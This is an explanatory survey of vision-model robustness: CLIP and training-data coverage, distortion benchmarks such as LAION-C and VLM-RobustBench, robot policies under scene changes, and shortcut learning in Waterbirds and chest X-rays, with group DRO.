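To test the effect of text, Fang and colleagues added captions to ImageNet, which has only labels. Many of its photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its 1.2 million training pictures. The text included the class name for 94% of these. They trained CLIP-style models on the pictures with their text, and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures with their labels. On most of the shifted tests, both kinds of model followed the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Using the text encoder from OpenAI's trained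 model raised accuracy but not effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also classes CLIP models trained on these captions as non-robust.

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing most of the text from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP does become robust. They started with an image encoder trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, found 1.7 million pictures with exactly one match, and used these as labelled examples for an ordinary classifier. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The classifier's effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

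The wording of the class descriptions didn't matter for robustness. In more than a hundred trials with different templates, synonyms and even random words, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell substantially. Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses also raises effective robustness while lowering accuracy, because guessing is equally bad on every test. The contrastive loss didn't explain the robustness either, since several other contrastive methods produced little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet images.

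The remaining explanation was the source of the images. This conclusion relies on elimination, and some of the models tested were weak (the best caption-trained one reached 31.5% on ImageNet), but the experiments with and without text both support it. They do not show which property of web images matters.

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues studied models trained on mixtures of data sources in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022). According to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), they found that a model trained on a mixture has an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone. Adding images from a less suitable source could therefore make a model less robust on a given test. However, each source already contained several kinds of image, so the experiments couldn't show which kind was responsible.

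### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked how much of CLIP's success on sketches and paintings comes from having trained on sketches and paintings. They distinguish two ways training data can spoil a test. With *sample contamination*, the training set contains the test images or near copies of them. With *domain contamination*, it contains other images of the same kind. For example, even if a test set's pencil drawing of a dog has no copy in the training data, pencil drawings are not a new kind of image for a model trained on a million of them.

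The duplicate check on the original CLIP addressed only copies, as did a 2023 study. That study removed training images very similar to the test sets and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that at least 6.4% of the 187 million images left in that training set were renditions.

To separate the kinds of image properly, the researchers used LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with text. Earlier work had removed near duplicates from it, leaving about 200 million images. The researchers labelled 19,000 of these and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to texture. Photographs and realistic computer graphics keep fine texture, while sketches, paintings and clip art have flat or simplified texture. They counted a tattoo on a clearly visible hand as ambiguous.

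They then trained one classifier to find natural images in the whole collection and another to find renditions. They made both strict enough that 98% of the images accepted in a validation sample were correct. At this setting the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions, but the collection was so large that this still yielded about 57 million images for LAION-Natural and about 16 million for LAION-Rendition. The test sets also needed cleaning. Of 1,000 pictures sampled from ImageNet-R, 22 were ordinary photographs and 119 were ambiguous.

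They used this data to build training sets of equal size with different shares of renditions, and trained CLIP models on them from scratch. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training set (about 57 million images) | Photographic tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
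| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions cut the model's accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce its accuracy on photographs. On most of the rendition tests, a model trained only on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of one trained on a random web sample, and this proportion hardly changed across training sets of 4 to 57 million images.

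A score of 17.8% is still far above chance, which is under 1% on tests with hundreds of classes, so a model does learn something about drawings from photographs. In another experiment, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score on the rendition tests. But a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of extra photographs.

The photograph-only models matched the effective robustness of ordinary web-trained models on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so exposure to drawings can't be why CLIP does well on objects at odd angles. The training set still included the web's many photographs taken at odd angles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect other kinds of image to behave as renditions did, but they tested only the split between photographs and renditions.

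The experiment did not balance the objects shown in the two collections. If some classes appear mostly as drawings on the web, removing the drawings also removes most images of those classes. The models were also small, and the largest training set had a seventh as many images as the original CLIP's. The ratio stayed steady across a fourteenfold range of sizes, which is a reason to expect a similar result at full scale, but the experiment did not test this.

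### Distortions that are rare on the web

The wide coverage of web-scale data is a problem for tests of image damage as well. ImageNet-C, the standard test since 2019, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found similarly damaged images in LAION, so a web-trained model may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already learned from blurred and noisy pictures. They designed six distortions that should hardly ever occur online and applied each at five strengths to ImageNet test pictures grouped into 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair.

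They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the person then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Accurate blocks of trials earned a small bonus. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so about six people saw each one, and the "best person" in the table below differs from row to row.

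| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of a grid | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched: regions shift sideways and the colour channels separate | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines: short bent strokes replace the picture | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard: alternate squares become lighter and darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
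| Geometric shapes: circles, squares and stars cover the picture | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers: patches of other pictures cover the picture | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The average person scored 47.0%, and the best people scored 55.2%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but their makers have since replaced both. A ResNet-50 with 81.2% accuracy on undistorted ImageNet scored just 19.9% on the distorted images.

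Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input, not merely more familiar with the usual tests. Their result is the strongest evidence against explaining all of the improvement by training-data coverage, though it depends on the distortions being new to the models. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C, so its distortions are at least less familiar. But the underlying pictures come from ImageNet, and many of the tested models had trained on ImageNet after their web training. Some had also learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which resembles recognising an object behind stickers. Li and colleagues suggest this may be why the models lead on covered pictures.

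Background may also help models outperform people on the images with stickers. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models identify it from the parts of the background still visible. Background can be a useful cue, but using it does not necessarily make a model better at recognising objects. The mosaic, glitched and vertical-line distortions disrupt the whole picture, and on these the best models and the best people score within about 4 points of each other.

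People and models also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measure this with *error consistency*, written κ (kappa):

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the fraction of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and *p*ₑ is the fraction expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose each is right on 60% of the pictures. By chance, both would be right on 36% and both wrong on 16%, so *p*ₑ is 0.52. If they agree on 70%, κ is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. A κ of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same pictures.

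The values on LAION-C did not exceed about 0.45, which is in the range that Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found for older models when they compared them with human observers in *Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision* (2021). Models have become much more accurate on distorted pictures since then, but their errors are not noticeably more like people's. Someone checking such a model therefore can't assume that it will struggle with the pictures that look hard to a person.

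### What fine-tuning costs

Developers often fine-tune a web-trained model, which means training it further on labelled pictures for a particular task. Fine-tuning usually raises the model's accuracy on that task but can remove some of the robustness it gained from web data.

Radford and colleagues found that fitting a classifier to ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there but slightly lowered its average accuracy on seven tests with shifted image distributions. They left CLIP's image encoder unchanged and used ImageNet's training labels to fit a simple classifier on top of it. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they equate to about three years of progress on the benchmark. Accuracy also rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure. It fell on the other four still-image tests, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet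 and 4.7 on the renditions in ImageNet-R.

The encoder did not change, so the loss must come from how the classifier uses its features. The zero-shot classifier gets its description of a banana from text, while the fitted one learns whichever features separate bananas from other classes in ImageNet's photographs, including some that may not work in a sketch. Radford and colleagues suggest that the gain on ImageNet may come mainly from such cues, but say they have no confident answer. Their results with less data fit this explanation. A classifier fitted to 16 pictures per class equalled the zero-shot model on ImageNet but was less robust, and most of its remaining advantage in robustness disappeared as the number of pictures grew.

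Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder's weights, so it can alter features that are useful on other kinds of image. Effective robustness falls almost continuously during fine-tuning, according to a 2021 study by Andreassen and colleagues cited by Fang and colleagues. However, *Interpreting CLIP* reports that models fine-tuned on ImageNet, though less robust than their zero-shot versions, keep a significant part of the advantage over models trained only on ImageNet.

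Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning can recover part of the loss, as Wortsman and colleagues showed with CLIP. If θ₀ stands for all the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ for those afterwards, the averaged model has the weights

θ = (1 − *α*)θ₀ + *α*θ₁

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1. An *α* of 0 gives back the original model and an *α* of 1 gives the fine-tuned one. For two unrelated networks, such an average would normally be useless. It works here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and moves the weights only a moderate distance, so the models in between are accurate too. They can keep much of the gain on the new task while losing less on other kinds of picture. The developer still has to choose *α*, ideally with some pictures from the conditions in which the model will work.

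### Wider coverage or real generalisation?

Radford and colleagues themselves suspected that CLIP's robustness came largely from the breadth of its training data. CLIP reads digitally printed text well, but it scored only 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, lower than a simple classifier trained on raw pixels. They searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling MNIST's digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the underlying brittleness of deep networks and instead relies on training data so varied that nearly every input is effectively in-distribution.

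In the photograph-only experiment, most of the accuracy on drawings and paintings disappeared once similar images were missing from training, which supports the view that the robustness came from having seen such images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than standard models on natural distribution shifts, such as sketches and new photographs, but generally not on the rest of the benchmark. A general ability to cope with unfamiliar images should have helped there too.

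Training-data coverage explains the LAION-C results less well. The best models did not do far worse than people on glitched pictures and vertical lines, as they should have if models could handle only what they had trained on. Still, when Li and colleagues fine-tuned a web-trained model on pictures with these distortions, its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51% to 94%. So the best models generalise to some distortions they are unlikely to have seen, but they do much better after training on them.

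It is not yet known why CLIP has such a large lead on ObjectNet. Finding out would require repeating the photograph-only experiment, but removing images with unusual viewpoints or backgrounds instead of drawings.

Which explanation is right hardly matters to someone searching holiday photographs, because the web is full of similar pictures. It matters more when a task is rare online. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy could be close to random at judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph, even though pictures of cars are common online.

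## How do current multimodal models cope with blurred, resized or rotated images?

Image damage is easier to study than a change of source, because a tester can apply it to pictures that already have correct labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from 15 corruptions, each at five strengths. For each corruption, they added up a model's error rates over the five strengths and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network. The average of the 15 ratios is the *mean corruption error*. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so its errors on damaged pictures averaged about three quarters of AlexNet's, compared with 55% on clean pictures. They also measured how much damage raised each model's error rate, and found hardly any improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

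Some newer tests ask VLMs questions about damaged pictures instead of asking for a label.

### 133 ways to alter an image

*VLM-RobustBench*, a March 2026 paper from the University of Edinburgh, tested 11 open-weight VLMs (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It altered images in 49 ways. Forty-two of these were applied at three strengths and seven, such as mirroring or removing colour, at only one, for a total of 133 settings. The multiple-choice questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which tests specialist knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question. The main averages cover the nine models that answered with a single letter and leave out the two that reason at length before answering.

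Most mild alterations had little effect. Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of the mild settings lowered the MMBench score by a point or less. The table shows how many points two of the families lost on average.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL, mild | Qwen3-VL, strong | InternVL3.5, mild | InternVL3.5, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic warping (stretching small regions unevenly) | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
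| Zoom blur (streaks outwards from the centre) | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise (grain, as in low light) | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur (as through frosted glass) | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The largest single loss was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B on strongly enlarged pictures. Rotation did much less harm. The strongest rotation, 30 degrees, was not among the five most damaging strong alterations on MMBench for any of the nine models. Flipping the picture vertically lowered scores by 10.3 points on average.

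Mild glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points across the nine models, while darkening a picture to a tenth of its brightness lowered them by 1.6. The darkening figure may be too low, because the paper also gives an average loss of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models, which would mean the other six lost only about 0.4 on average. Either way, darkening did less harm than mild glass blur, though it looks far more drastic to a person.

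The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the cause is how vision transformers cut an image into patches. Warping and glass blur rearrange what is inside each patch, while darkening leaves every edge in place.

It's also doubtful that "mild" glass blur is the mildest. In all four families, strong glass blur hurt performance less than mild glass blur. The amount of smoothing is the only setting listed as changing between levels. If the software displaced pixels equally at every level, the extra smoothing in the "strong" version would soften the resulting jagged edges and could make the image easier to read.

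The enlargement result has a more serious problem: it is unclear from the description of the method whether the software cropped the enlarged pictures back to their original size. The strongest setting makes a picture six times as wide and six times as high, which by itself removes no information. But if the software then cropped the pictures, the models saw only a thirty-sixth of each one, and a loss of 30 points would not show that they are fragile.

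Some alterations can also change the right answer. Mirroring swaps left and right and makes text hard to read, and inverting the colours (a loss of 10.1 points) turns a red car cyan. On MMBench, the average loss was largest for questions about image style, which many of the alterations change. The researchers did not check whether people could still answer the questions.

### How much of the picture's contribution is lost?

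To allow for language priors, the Edinburgh researchers also ran every model with the images removed and defined two measures:

visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy without the image

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered images) / visual gain

Qwen3-VL-8B answers 90.2% of MMBench questions correctly with clean images and 42.0% without images, a visual gain of 48.2 points. Strong enlargement, the most damaging alteration for this model, lowers accuracy by 30.2 points. The relative corruption error is the share of the visual gain that is lost, here 30.2/48.2, or about 63%. A value above 100% means that the model would do better with no image.

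The average visual gain is 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Models have less to lose on MMMU-Pro when the image is altered, which helps explain why the worst losses there, between 5.6 and 14.5 points, look so much smaller.

### Do larger models hold up better?

How well current multimodal models cope with blurred, resized or rotated images depends on the measure used, as results for the Qwen3-VL family show. The number in each model's name is its parameter count in billions, though the 30B model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time.

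| Model and question set | Clean accuracy | Worst loss (points) | Accuracy under the worst alteration | Share of visual gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, MMBench | 88.4% | 26.3 | 62.1% | 55% |
| 8B, MMBench | 90.2% | 30.2 | 60.0% | 63% |
| 30B, MMBench | 90.7% | 29.4 | 61.3% | 62% |
| 4B, MMMU-Pro | 31.5% | 7.4 | 24.1% | 104% |
| 8B, MMMU-Pro | 35.2% | 9.0 | 26.2% | 79% |
| 30B, MMMU-Pro | 40.7% | 14.5 | 26.2% | 85% |

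On MMBench, clean accuracy rises by 2.3 points from the 4B model to the 30B model, but the largest drop caused by an alteration also grows by 3.1 points, so accuracy under the worst alteration hardly changes. Averaged over all 133 settings, the larger model does better. The researchers also computed a mean corruption error in the style of ImageNet-C, which falls from 77.5% to 62.9%. This reduction of about 19% is close to the reduction in errors on clean images, which is about 20%.

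On MMMU-Pro, the 30B model gains more from the images than the 4B model does, so it has more points to lose. It loses almost twice as many points, but a smaller share of that gain.

Reasoning at length also gave Qwen3-VL-8B almost no advantage under the worst image alterations. The reasoning version scored 50.0% on MMMU-Pro with unaltered images, nearly 15 points above the ordinary version. Under the alterations that hurt each most, the two scored 26.9% and 26.2%.

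*VLM-RobustBench* gives no confidence intervals and uses small samples (869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro). Several MMMU-Pro scores, such as 31.5%, can't come from 532 questions (167 correct answers make 31.4% and 168 make 31.6%), so fewer questions may have been scored. Judging by how many answers changed, the standard error of the worst loss on MMBench is about 1.7 points for each Qwen model, so the 3.1-point difference between the 4B and 30B models could be due to chance. The 104% in the table depends on one or two questions.

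Chance also affects the finding that stronger damage is often less harmful. The loss did not grow steadily with strength in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. The researchers rule out sampling variation because they fixed the random seeds, but that only makes a run repeatable. A different sample of questions could still have put the three strengths in a different order.

Other evidence on whether more capable models are more robust is mixed. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark with 14 corruptions and seven question sets, on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

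### Closed models

*VLM-RobustBench* includes no closed frontier models, but *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six of Google's Gemini models, from versions 2.5 to 3.5, and eight other models. Each of its 273 examples combines text and audio with a picture or video. Annotators discarded about a fifth of the altered pictures and recordings because people could no longer interpret them, so the models' mistakes are not simply due to ruined input.

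Heavy visual noise lowered the Gemini models' scores by 8.9 to 15.6 points. Blur and low resolution lowered them by at most 3.4 points, and sometimes not at all. The text and audio may have made up for some of the missing detail.

Newer Gemini models scored higher on clean input, but noise lowered their accuracy by at least as much as it did for older ones. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, clean accuracy rose from 79.1% to 84.2% and accuracy with noise from 70.3% to 73.6%. From 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, clean accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.4%, but accuracy with noise fell from 63.6% to 62.8%. Each score has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the comparison is only suggestive.

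Blur matters more when the answer depends on fine detail. In *THEMIS* (2026), a test of whether models can detect fraud in scientific images, blurring lowered GPT-5's score for locating copied-and-moved regions by more than 23%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became much worse at locating other kinds of manipulation. Blurring removes the edges and textures that reveal a manipulation, so we can't infer much from these results about ordinary photographs.

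Training can reduce how much accuracy models lose on degraded images. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports tests of a new training method on 11 benchmarks. On one of them, heavy noise lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 4.5 points, from 61.9% to 57.4%. With the new method, accuracy fell by 3.1 points, from 63.5% to 60.4%.

### Clear pictures with distracting content

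A sharp image can also mislead a model. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but irrelevant content to images from mathematics and general-knowledge tests. People designed the first 100 additions, which AI models then used as examples for editing the remaining images. Human experts checked every result and kept 506 images in which the right answer had not changed.

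Sun and colleagues compared six reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. All six lost more accuracy than their base models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | With distracting content | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9–83.4% | 61.3–75.3% | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Its reasoning version | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
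| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

The newer ordinary Qwen model lost much less than the older one, and GPT-5 lost about half as much as GPT-4o. Newer models therefore seem to have partly overcome their weakness to distraction, even if training a given model to reason makes that weakness worse.

Models mentioned the added content more often when they answered wrongly. GPT-5 mentioned it in 9% of its correct answers and 53% of its wrong ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that models reason from the added content as if it were evidence. That is plausible, but a model that can't find the answer may also describe everything in the picture.

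With ordinary blur, noise and weather effects, the reasoning models kept about the same share of their accuracy as their base models. This seems to conflict with the reasoning models' large losses in *VLM-RobustBench*. One difference is that Sun and colleagues let the base models write out their reasoning too, whereas the Edinburgh researchers' main comparison used single-letter answers. In the Edinburgh tests on MMMU-Pro, the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B lost an average of about half a point with single-letter answers and 3.1 points when told to think step by step, close to the reasoning version's 3.8. Writing out the reasoning, with or without special training, probably makes a model depend more on the image.

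*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, many of them image encoders of the kind that VLMs use, on three kinds of misleading image. The first had a wrong name written on or near the object, and the second were the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. For the third, a search program adjusted an image generator's prompts, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", until the resulting pictures fooled a classifier.

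Given ten animals to choose from, CLIP identified the right one in only 38% of the generated pictures. Versions of CLIP with extra training to resist adversarial attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A and on photographs with misleading labels. SigLIP2, a newer family of encoders, did best in nearly every test. Jia and colleagues call all three kinds of variation natural, but the generated pictures come from a search for failures, so the 38% can't be used to estimate how often CLIP would fail on ordinary animal pictures.

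### Robots that see the scene from a new angle

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on simulated robot tasks such as picking up a named object. It changed seven conditions one at a time, including the camera, the lighting and the layout of objects. The table shows success rates for five of the models.

| Robot policy | Original scene | New camera view | New lighting | New layout |
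|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 72.3% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 34.3% |

Four of these policies have success rates within 3 percentage points of one another in the original scene, but their success rates with a new camera view range from 4% to 60%. Some changes moved the camera up to twice as far away or swung it between 15 and 75 degrees around the scene, while others turned it by only a few degrees.

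A second camera on the robot's wrist helps a lot because its close-up view changes little when the main camera moves. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still completed 43% to 67% of their tasks.

The layout tests suggest that many policies had learned to reach for a location rather than a particular object. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene had little effect on the success of five of the ten policies, but moving the target lowered success sharply. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often reached for the original object.

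Fei and colleagues then trained one policy further on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its success rate on their full benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. It rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera views, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started in a different position. The training scenes came from the same automated process as the test scenes, so the gain shows that a policy can learn to handle the kinds of change it was trained on, but not how it would handle other kinds.

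## What happens when a model relies on a cue that merely accompanies the answer?

A robot relies on a shortcut if it reaches for the usual place regardless of which object the instruction names. Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a network might learn by the images on which they work. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training images. Overfitted rules work on those images but fail on new ones from the same source. A shortcut works on both sets but fails on images from other sources, where the intended rule still works.

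Animals take shortcuts as well. In one experiment that Geirhos and colleagues recount, rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite having very poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and their apparent skill disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

A network learns a shortcut only when the training data contains a cue that correlates with the label and training favours that cue over the intended one. Training uses whatever features lower the loss, and networks tend to learn the simplest ones first.

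### Waterbirds

In the Waterbirds dataset, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the cue is the background. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a picture of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). A model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background.

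| Group | Training pictures | Accuracy of a rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 95% |

The four group sizes come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which assigns them to the groups differently. The assignment here follows the dataset's makers, who count 56 waterbirds on land.

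In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that there are enough rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. A model that classified birds by background alone would get half of these pictures right. But published averages weight the four combinations of bird and background by their shares of the training set, and by that measure the same model would score 95%.

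A ResNet-50 with standard training averaged 97.3% on this measure but only 60.0% in its worst group. It classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it can't have relied on the background alone. But a network can fit so few exceptions individually without learning much that applies to new pictures of waterbirds on land.

### The hospital in the X-ray

The same thing happens in medicine, with real images rather than artificial ones like the pasted birds. Geirhos and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which a network learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to identify the hospital system behind a scan almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible in the image. By combining this with how common pneumonia was at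 each hospital, it could make fairly good predictions without much information about the lungs.

As a hypothetical example, suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, with pneumonia in 400 of A's and 50 of B's. A model that reads only the token gives every scan from A a high score and every scan from B a low one. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without at random from the pooled test set, the model ranks the patient with pneumonia higher 75% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital it does no better than chance, because all the scans there carry the same token.

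Scoring each hospital separately would expose this problem, and so would testing at a hospital that contributed no training scans. A random split can't expose it, as in the stars and moons example.

Accuracy gaps between groups are also larger on chest X-rays than on the artificial bird images. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the accuracy of models with standard training had a standard deviation across groups of 12.7 percentage points on Waterbirds and 31.5 on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The best of the 22 remedies they tried brought accuracy on CheXpert's worst group to 75.1%.

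### Texture or shape?

A misleading cue can also be part of the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise a cat by its outline or its fur. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all of which the four networks in the main test had classified correctly. From these they made 1,280 images with conflicting cues, covering 16 categories.

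People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. They were told that there was no right answer. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Observer | Answers that followed the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
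| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Many of the images were hard for both people and networks, and these percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, but the difference is still very large.

Texture is often enough to classify an ImageNet picture. A network that could use only patches 9 pixels wide, too small to show an object's shape, had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the test pictures. To remove the link between texture and label, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. On this new set, the patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures followed shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture in a ResNet-50 trained on the original pictures came from the training data, not the architecture.

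The retrained network also coped better than the ordinary one with almost every distortion the researchers tried, except blur, and they attributed this to its reliance on shape. Figures from Kirichenko and colleagues cast doubt on that explanation. ImageNet-C, in the last column, tests 15 kinds of image damage.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Answers that followed the shape | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
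|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Repainted ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 20.5% | 76.8% | 42.3% |

The network in the last row is as biased toward texture as the ordinary one, yet it is more accurate on damaged pictures. The most shape-biased network is slightly less accurate on them than the ordinary network, although it keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy (63% against 52%). Training on more varied pictures probably improves robustness more than a bias toward shape does.

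The original comparison used four networks from 2012 to 2015 that were trained only on ImageNet. Web-trained models can make much better use of shape, as CLIP's lead on black-and-white sketches showed. But a sketch has no competing texture, so that result doesn't show which cue CLIP would follow if shape and texture conflicted.

### Training for the worst group

Standard training minimises the average loss over all pictures. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so mistakes on them hardly affect that average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

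θ* = arg min over θ of max over *g* of *L*_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and *L*_g(θ) for the average loss over the training pictures in group *g*. Somebody has to assign every training picture to a group beforehand. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* gives an algorithm that keeps a priority *q*_g for each group, with the priorities summing to 1, and repeats four steps:

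1. Draw a group at random and a training picture from it.
2. Multiply the group's priority by e^(*ηℓ*), where *ℓ* is the loss on that picture and *η* is a step size.
3. Rescale all the priorities so that they sum to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the picture, in proportion to the group's priority.

Say that four groups start with priorities of 0.25, the step size is 0.5, and a picture of a waterbird on land has a loss of 2. The group's priority is multiplied by e, or about 2.72, and after rescaling it stands at 0.475, while the other three fall to 0.175 each. The next waterbird on land will therefore change the network almost twice as much as before. (Real step sizes are usually much smaller.)

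At first, group DRO often did no better than standard training. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are the rare group, both methods reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group on new pictures. Both networks had fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had no worst group left to improve.

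Group DRO works when the model can't fit the training data perfectly, for example because training stops early or large weights are strongly penalized. With such a penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for standard training. Standard training did much worse than it had without the penalty, because a network that can't fit every example gets the best average by fitting the common groups and getting more of the rare ones wrong. Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and testing. To account for this, developers can add *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the group's size and *C* is a constant they tune. This adjustment raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

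### Retraining only the last layer

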